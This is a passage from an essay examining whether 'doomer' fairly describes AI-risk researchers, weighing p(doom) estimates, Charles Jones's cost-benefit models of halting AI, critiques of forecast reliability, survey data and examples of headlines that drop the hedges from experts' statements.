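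Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree mostly about what would happen if careful developers stopped. Stopping could leave the risk unchanged or even increase it if less careful rivals carried on, but a ban that bound everyone could remove much of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can therefore reasonably take either side, depending on how likely they think governments, including China's, are to agree to a ban and enforce it.

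People who agree about the danger also disagree about where to work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, while Evan Hubinger publicly backed his warning and stayed to lead the company's alignment research. Axios reported that in the same week Paul Christiano, who has warned about an AI takeover, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Some people join an AI company because they worry about what it will build, and others leave for the same reason, so a person's job is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is.

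### Why concern does not require certainty

A precaution is worth taking when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

*probability of catastrophe × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost*

Suppose a mandatory testing programme would cost $5,000 per person and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If we value each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use to assess safety rules, someone who puts that risk at 5% would value the programme at 0.05 × $10 million × 0.1, or $50,000 per person. Someone who puts it at 90% would value the programme at $900,000 per person. Both should support it, because even the lower figure is ten times the cost.

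If a long halt to AI development removed half the risk but cost $500,000 per person in lost income and medical progress, the person at 5% would value the halt at $250,000 and oppose it, while the person at 90% would value it at $4.5 million and support it. Few people could pay that much, so these amounts are useful for comparing the two opinions, not as prices.

Dividing the cost by the other two terms gives the probability at which each measure becomes worthwhile, which is 0.5% for the testing programme and 10% for the halt. On these invented figures, Hinton's 10–20% would justify the halt, though he thinks humanity will probably survive. LeCun, who has put the risk below 0.01%, would value the testing programme at less than $100 and reject it. Everyone from 10% to 99% would support both measures, and the disagreement about whether to act at all would be between people below 0.5% and people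 above it.

People who give the same probability can still reach different answers, because they may disagree about how much of the risk a halt would remove. Someone whose estimate is 90% may think a halt would collapse within a year and so remove only 1% of the risk. They would then value the halt at $90,000 and oppose it.

### Jones's model of the trade-off

The main downside of halting AI is losing the benefits it would have brought. The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares these benefits with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024). He assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries some chance of killing everyone.

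Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore equivalent to each person losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain from growth, so society should use the AI. At a risk of 2% a year, the loss is 12%, and society should shut the AI down at once. Jones chose the two risk figures to illustrate the trade-off and says they are "completely made up". In his model, a difference of one percentage point is enough to reverse the decision.

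Even if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the best time to stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best choice in Jones's model is to use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, as economists often assume, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

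In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking. Higher risk aversion, in the economic sense, means that extra money loses its value faster.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth only | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

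Better health matters so much because rich people gain little from more wealth but a great deal from living twice as long. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, someone who expected AI to bring only faster growth should refuse a 5% risk of extinction, while someone who expected it to double lifespans should accept a 25% risk. Of these two people, the one with the *lower* p(doom) would want to stop. Amodei, who expects great benefits from AI, might agree with the second column, though his 25% was for things going very badly and not for extinction alone.

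The effect of giving more weight to the distant future depends on whether AI also reduces death rates. In Jones's calculations for an AI that makes people almost limitlessly rich, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because future generations would live longer too.

Jones leaves out considerations that many concerned researchers think are decisive. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to recover, and they would accept less risk. His basic model also has only two options, using the AI or not using it. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk, which is close to what advocates of a slowdown want. We therefore can't use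 the model to decide whether to stop, but it does show why knowing someone's p(doom) isn't enough to predict their answer.

### Hearing "not certain" as "not serious"

Most researchers who worry about AI risk are not certain of doom, but they can still be very worried, because a disaster that probably won't happen can be likely enough to fear. Hinton's range of 10–20%, for example, includes the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, which is about 17%.

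Governments and the public already make large sacrifices to avoid much smaller risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its economic output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. A 10% risk of extinction would make each person's risk of death more than 30 times as high. Jones admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount to give up.

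Jones also estimates how much society should spend on making AI safer if it is going to build it anyway. The amount depends on how dangerous AI is, how much the spending reduces the danger, and how highly people value the rest of their lives. His main estimate is 15.8% of economic output a year for a decade if the extinction risk is only 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. These figures count only people alive today, and including future generations would raise them. The spending would not be worthwhile if the risk were low and the money did little to reduce it. Nobody has good evidence of how much it would reduce the risk, so critics can fairly question his assumption about that. But people who expect to survive can still consistently support the spending.

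Uncertainty about the risk is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't make the danger smaller in the meantime, so disagreement among experts isn't a reason to ignore them. For a single decision, someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49% should treat it as 25%, the average of the two.

Amodei's optimism also depends on precautions. In his November essay, he wrote that "with the right choices" developers and governments could make the risks "very small". The choices he has in mind include slowing down.

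## Whether the label is a fair simplification

Any short name for a group leaves something out. Someone who defends the word "doomer" can admit that concerned researchers disagree about the odds, the dangers and the remedies, and still think readers learn roughly what they need to know from it.

### If the numbers are only guesses

Critics often say that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so it matters little whether someone's p(doom) is 10% or 90%. Geoffrey Hinton agrees that the numbers are guesses, and called his own 10–20% for an AI takeover a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

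Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks averaging the estimates doesn't help, because an average of baseless numbers is also baseless. She also argues that when a famous expert gives a p(doom), the public has only the expert's reputation to go on.

In a CNN story that Scripps News republished, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". By this standard, a moderate estimate is worse than an extreme one. If everyone is alive in 2037, a forecast that gave extinction by 2036 a 90% chance would look bad, but one that gave it a 10% chance would look fine.

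Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most detailed case in 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic that an estimate is sound. An insurer can point to past accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event resembles the creation of superintelligence. An astronomer can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

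Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record doesn't help either. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ only slightly, and only on very rare events. Someone would have to score about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead.

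In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Critics of the essay defend the use of such probabilities. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that forecasts of rare or unique events can be useful for policy. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she has a professional interest in the question. Liron Shapira, in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. But Narayanan and Kapoor object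 to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to those who disagree, not to the principle of giving a unique event a probability.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are unreliable, a 10% estimate is not a claim of certainty. "Doomer" here describes what someone believes, and people can report a belief without being able to justify it. A witness who says that a stranger was "about forty, but I'm guessing" has not claimed to be sure of the stranger's age. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat 10% and 90% as different opinions, since they cite the wide spread of estimates as evidence that forecasters are guessing.

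Doubts about the numbers are a bigger problem for someone who is nearly certain than for someone who isn't. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton told CBS that the probability of a takeover was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and told the BBC that assuming a risk as low as 1% would be "very foolish". Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk has little basis for confidence that everyone will die, or that everyone will be fine.

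Because these estimates involve guesswork, small differences between them are meaningless. A researcher at 15% may be no more worried than one at 10%, so ranking people by p(doom) is mostly pointless. But large differences are meaningful, since someone at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as catastrophe and someone at 90% thinks the reverse.

### Moderates and drastic demands

A defender of the label could instead argue that one word may do for both moderates and extremists if they campaign for the same thing. A respected scientist who puts the chance of doom at 10% makes an appeal more credible by signing it alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky. Politicians can then cite the scientist in support of measures that, on this view, only near-certainty would justify. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, cited Hinton's 10–20% estimate when he argued for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

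One way to test the argument is to look at what joint appeals ask for. The most recent of the four below is a plan for the most advanced AI models. According to Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, Finland and 32 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, have approved it, and Hinton supports it.

| Appeal | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most advanced systems |
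| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority, with no specific measure |
| Future of Life Institute call, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support |
| Plan approved by 33 countries, 2026 | Compulsory tests, independent evaluators and common standards |

Someone could support three of these and still think that AI will probably turn out well. A six-month pause is short, the 2023 statement doesn't specify any measures, and the 33 governments are asking for the sort of checks that already apply to many dangerous products. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Hinton similarly asks for an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would require companies to show before release that a model does more good than harm. Governments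 require such evidence for new medicines without assuming that most medicines are deadly.

The October 2025 call is a harder case, because Hinton signed it and a ban on superintelligence is a drastic measure. But even strong critics of p(doom) accept that a risk short of near-certainty could justify drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor write that with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk would mean governments should consider "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". They oppose restrictions on AI development because they don't trust the 1%, or any other estimate. A reader of Hanania's article similarly thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for much the same response.

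Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the estimates, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, which also published the essay, asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. He concluded that uncertainty doesn't settle whether governments should restrict AI.

Some demands make sense only at a very high p(doom). The obvious example is Yudkowsky's willingness to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rogue data centre, but he wrote that article alone, and none of the four appeals asks for anything like it. A critic can fairly reply that a worldwide ban needs enforcement, and that people who sign an appeal for one should say how far they would go to enforce it. The signatories may not have thought about this, or may disagree with one another.

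Critics can fairly hold people responsible for the appeals they sign. "Hinton supports a ban on superintelligence" is short, accurate and open to criticism. Calling him a doomer adds only a suggestion about his beliefs that his signature doesn't support.

### People who accept the word

It is usually fair to call people what they call themselves. Shapira named his programme *Doom Debates*, and in his notes on the Narayanan and Kapoor essay he calls people on the other side "non-doomers". If some people worried about AI use the word without embarrassment, a journalist might reasonably wonder why anyone else should avoid it.

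But Shapira's choice of name isn't evidence of what Hinton believes. In a Guardian interview in November 2026, Hinton said he was not a "doomer", according to NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. "My gut is that we're still in control," he added, though he thought avoiding disaster would take a big effort. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that he doesn't see catastrophe as inevitable. In the Guardian interview, he also predicted a "Chernobyl" for AI by the end of 2027, meaning a disaster the world could recover from, such as a huge power cut or a week-long collapse of the financial system.

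Foreign reports of the interview interpret the word "doomer" differently. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026) explains to Hungarian readers that Hinton is not a doomer, meaning he does not necessarily think AI will exterminate humanity. Clubic's French report and Mediafax's Romanian *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* say only that he does not call himself a pessimist. A pessimist can be far from certain of extinction, so Hinton denies a much stronger claim in the Hungarian report than in the other two.

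Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, doesn't seem to like the vocabulary either. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him saying that "the word doom is kind of silly", before he pointed out that serious leaders in the industry have spoken of the potential for human extinction. He evidently thought the word made a serious worry sound less serious. The Information nonetheless titled an article about him *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

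Refusing the label isn't conclusive either, because people may reject an insulting name that describes them well, and Hinton can be bleak. In the documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, the director asks whether humanity is finished. According to TheWrap's review, Hinton answers that it might be and that he really doesn't know, then adds, "When I'm feeling slightly depressed, I think people are toast." Quoted without the rest of his answer, that last sentence would make him sound like a doomer. His stated estimates and his repeated "I don't know" are better evidence of what he believes than whether he accepts the name.

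### Whether people say what they really think

The published estimates may understate what researchers believe. In his resignation posts, quoted by Axios, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. Samuel Marks of Anthropic added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If they are right, a researcher who says 10% in an interview may privately be much closer to the certainty that the label suggests.

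The claim is plausible. A chief executive who announced a 60% chance of killing everyone would face difficult questions from investors and employees. Coxon had worked at two of the leading companies and was in a position to hear such conversations. He gave up his Anthropic stock by leaving when he did, although Mills reports that he still holds equity in OpenAI. But he described fear and gave no private probabilities, and Marks's remark about concern doesn't include a number either. Neither account shows that people privately think doom is likely, because someone can be frightened by a 10% chance of extinction.

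Surveys offer a partial check, because anonymous respondents have less reason to try to sound sensible. The February 2026 summit survey had a median of 25%, which is higher than many public estimates but far from certainty. If the true median were 90%, the typical respondent would have understated the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 27, reporting 3 to 1 against instead of 9 to 1 in favour.

Suppose instead that every respondent had halved their real estimate before answering. The true median would be 50%, and anyone who answered 45% or more would have a real estimate of at least 90%. Since the upper quartile of the published answers was 50%, at least a quarter of respondents would be that close to certain. That is much more than the published answers suggest, but still fewer than half.

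The existing surveys can't settle Coxon's claim about company leaders, however. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the large surveys, and a few dozen guests at a small meeting may worry that someone will guess which answer was theirs. A better test would ask the same executives and senior researchers for their estimate twice, once on the record and once through a system that hid their identity even from the people running the survey. If they trusted the system, the difference between their answers would show how much they soften their views in public.

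Critics cited by Axios suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, calls such scenarios "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. He says they appeal to the leading companies because they help to recruit a certain type of person.

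Estimates could also be too high without anyone being dishonest. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Forecasters also have a technical reason to give higher estimates. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Someone torn between 0.01% and 1% may therefore find it safer to say 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them out of the essay.

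Some concerned researchers may exaggerate their estimates while others understate them, and one person may do both with different audiences. An executive, for example, might sound calmer to investors and more alarmed to a senator. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but a defender of the label can't use both at once. If concerned researchers exaggerate, their real estimates are lower than the published ones and the label fits them worse. If they understate, the label may fit some of them better, but someone has to show by how much. A critic who treats every moderate answer as a cover for private certainty is making a claim that no answer could disprove, and Khlaaf makes the same complaint about predictions of extinction.

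### What a fair short description needs

Headlines and introductions are too short for a paragraph of qualifications, so a reasonable standard can't require one. A fair description of one person gives their name, the outcome they fear, the period their forecast covers, any condition they attach to it, and their probability if they have stated one. "Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone" is six words longer than "the AI doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky" and tells readers what he thinks.

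A description of a group needs to identify the group and show how much its members differ. The full range is often a poor summary, because "from 5% to 95%" gives the most extreme answer on each side as much prominence as the 57 answers in between. The median or the middle half of the answers is more informative.

The table shows three misleading statements with accurate replacements of similar length. Two come from coverage of Evan Hubinger's estimate. The third is invented, but typical of how people use the label.

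| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030" (Shendruk) | the greater than 10% chance Hubinger gives of AI killing everyone by about 2036 |
| "it could exterminate humanity within the decade" (Scripps News) | One Anthropic researcher sees a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years |
| AI doomers are sure that superintelligence will kill us all. | Half of 59 AI safety leaders see a 14–50% chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100. |

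Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few paragraphs later moves the deadline forward by about six years, which is an easy mistake to make. The Scripps News sentence attributes the warning to people in the AI industry, a group of hundreds of thousands that includes many who think the warning is nonsense. The sentence's "could" is accurate, but it would be equally accurate if the chance were one in a million.

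"Might" and "could" still matter when there is no number to report. Hinton told the Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing" AI. Tom's Guide quotes this in full but leaves "it might be that" out of its headline, which makes a possibility he raised sound like his conclusion. The headline could have kept the hedge without getting longer, for example as "We might have been better off never developing it."

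Readers can't tell from a label such as "optimist", "pessimist" or "alarmist" how likely someone thinks doom is. Lina Khan described herself as an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from a "techno-optimist", which would put their limit near 0.015%.

The people described should also recognise the wording as their view, both as a courtesy and as a check on accuracy. Hinton rejects "doomer" and says he doesn't know whether humanity will survive, so a writer who calls him one has to explain what the word adds. But the people described shouldn't have the final say, since a group might choose a name that flatters it. "AI safety community", for example, can imply that everyone outside the group is against safety. A description can be both blunt and accurate. Hinton told CNN that it would be "foolish to keep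 developing these things" before people understand how to live with them, so he could hardly object to "a scientist who thinks AI might kill everyone and wants companies to stop until they know how to make it safe".
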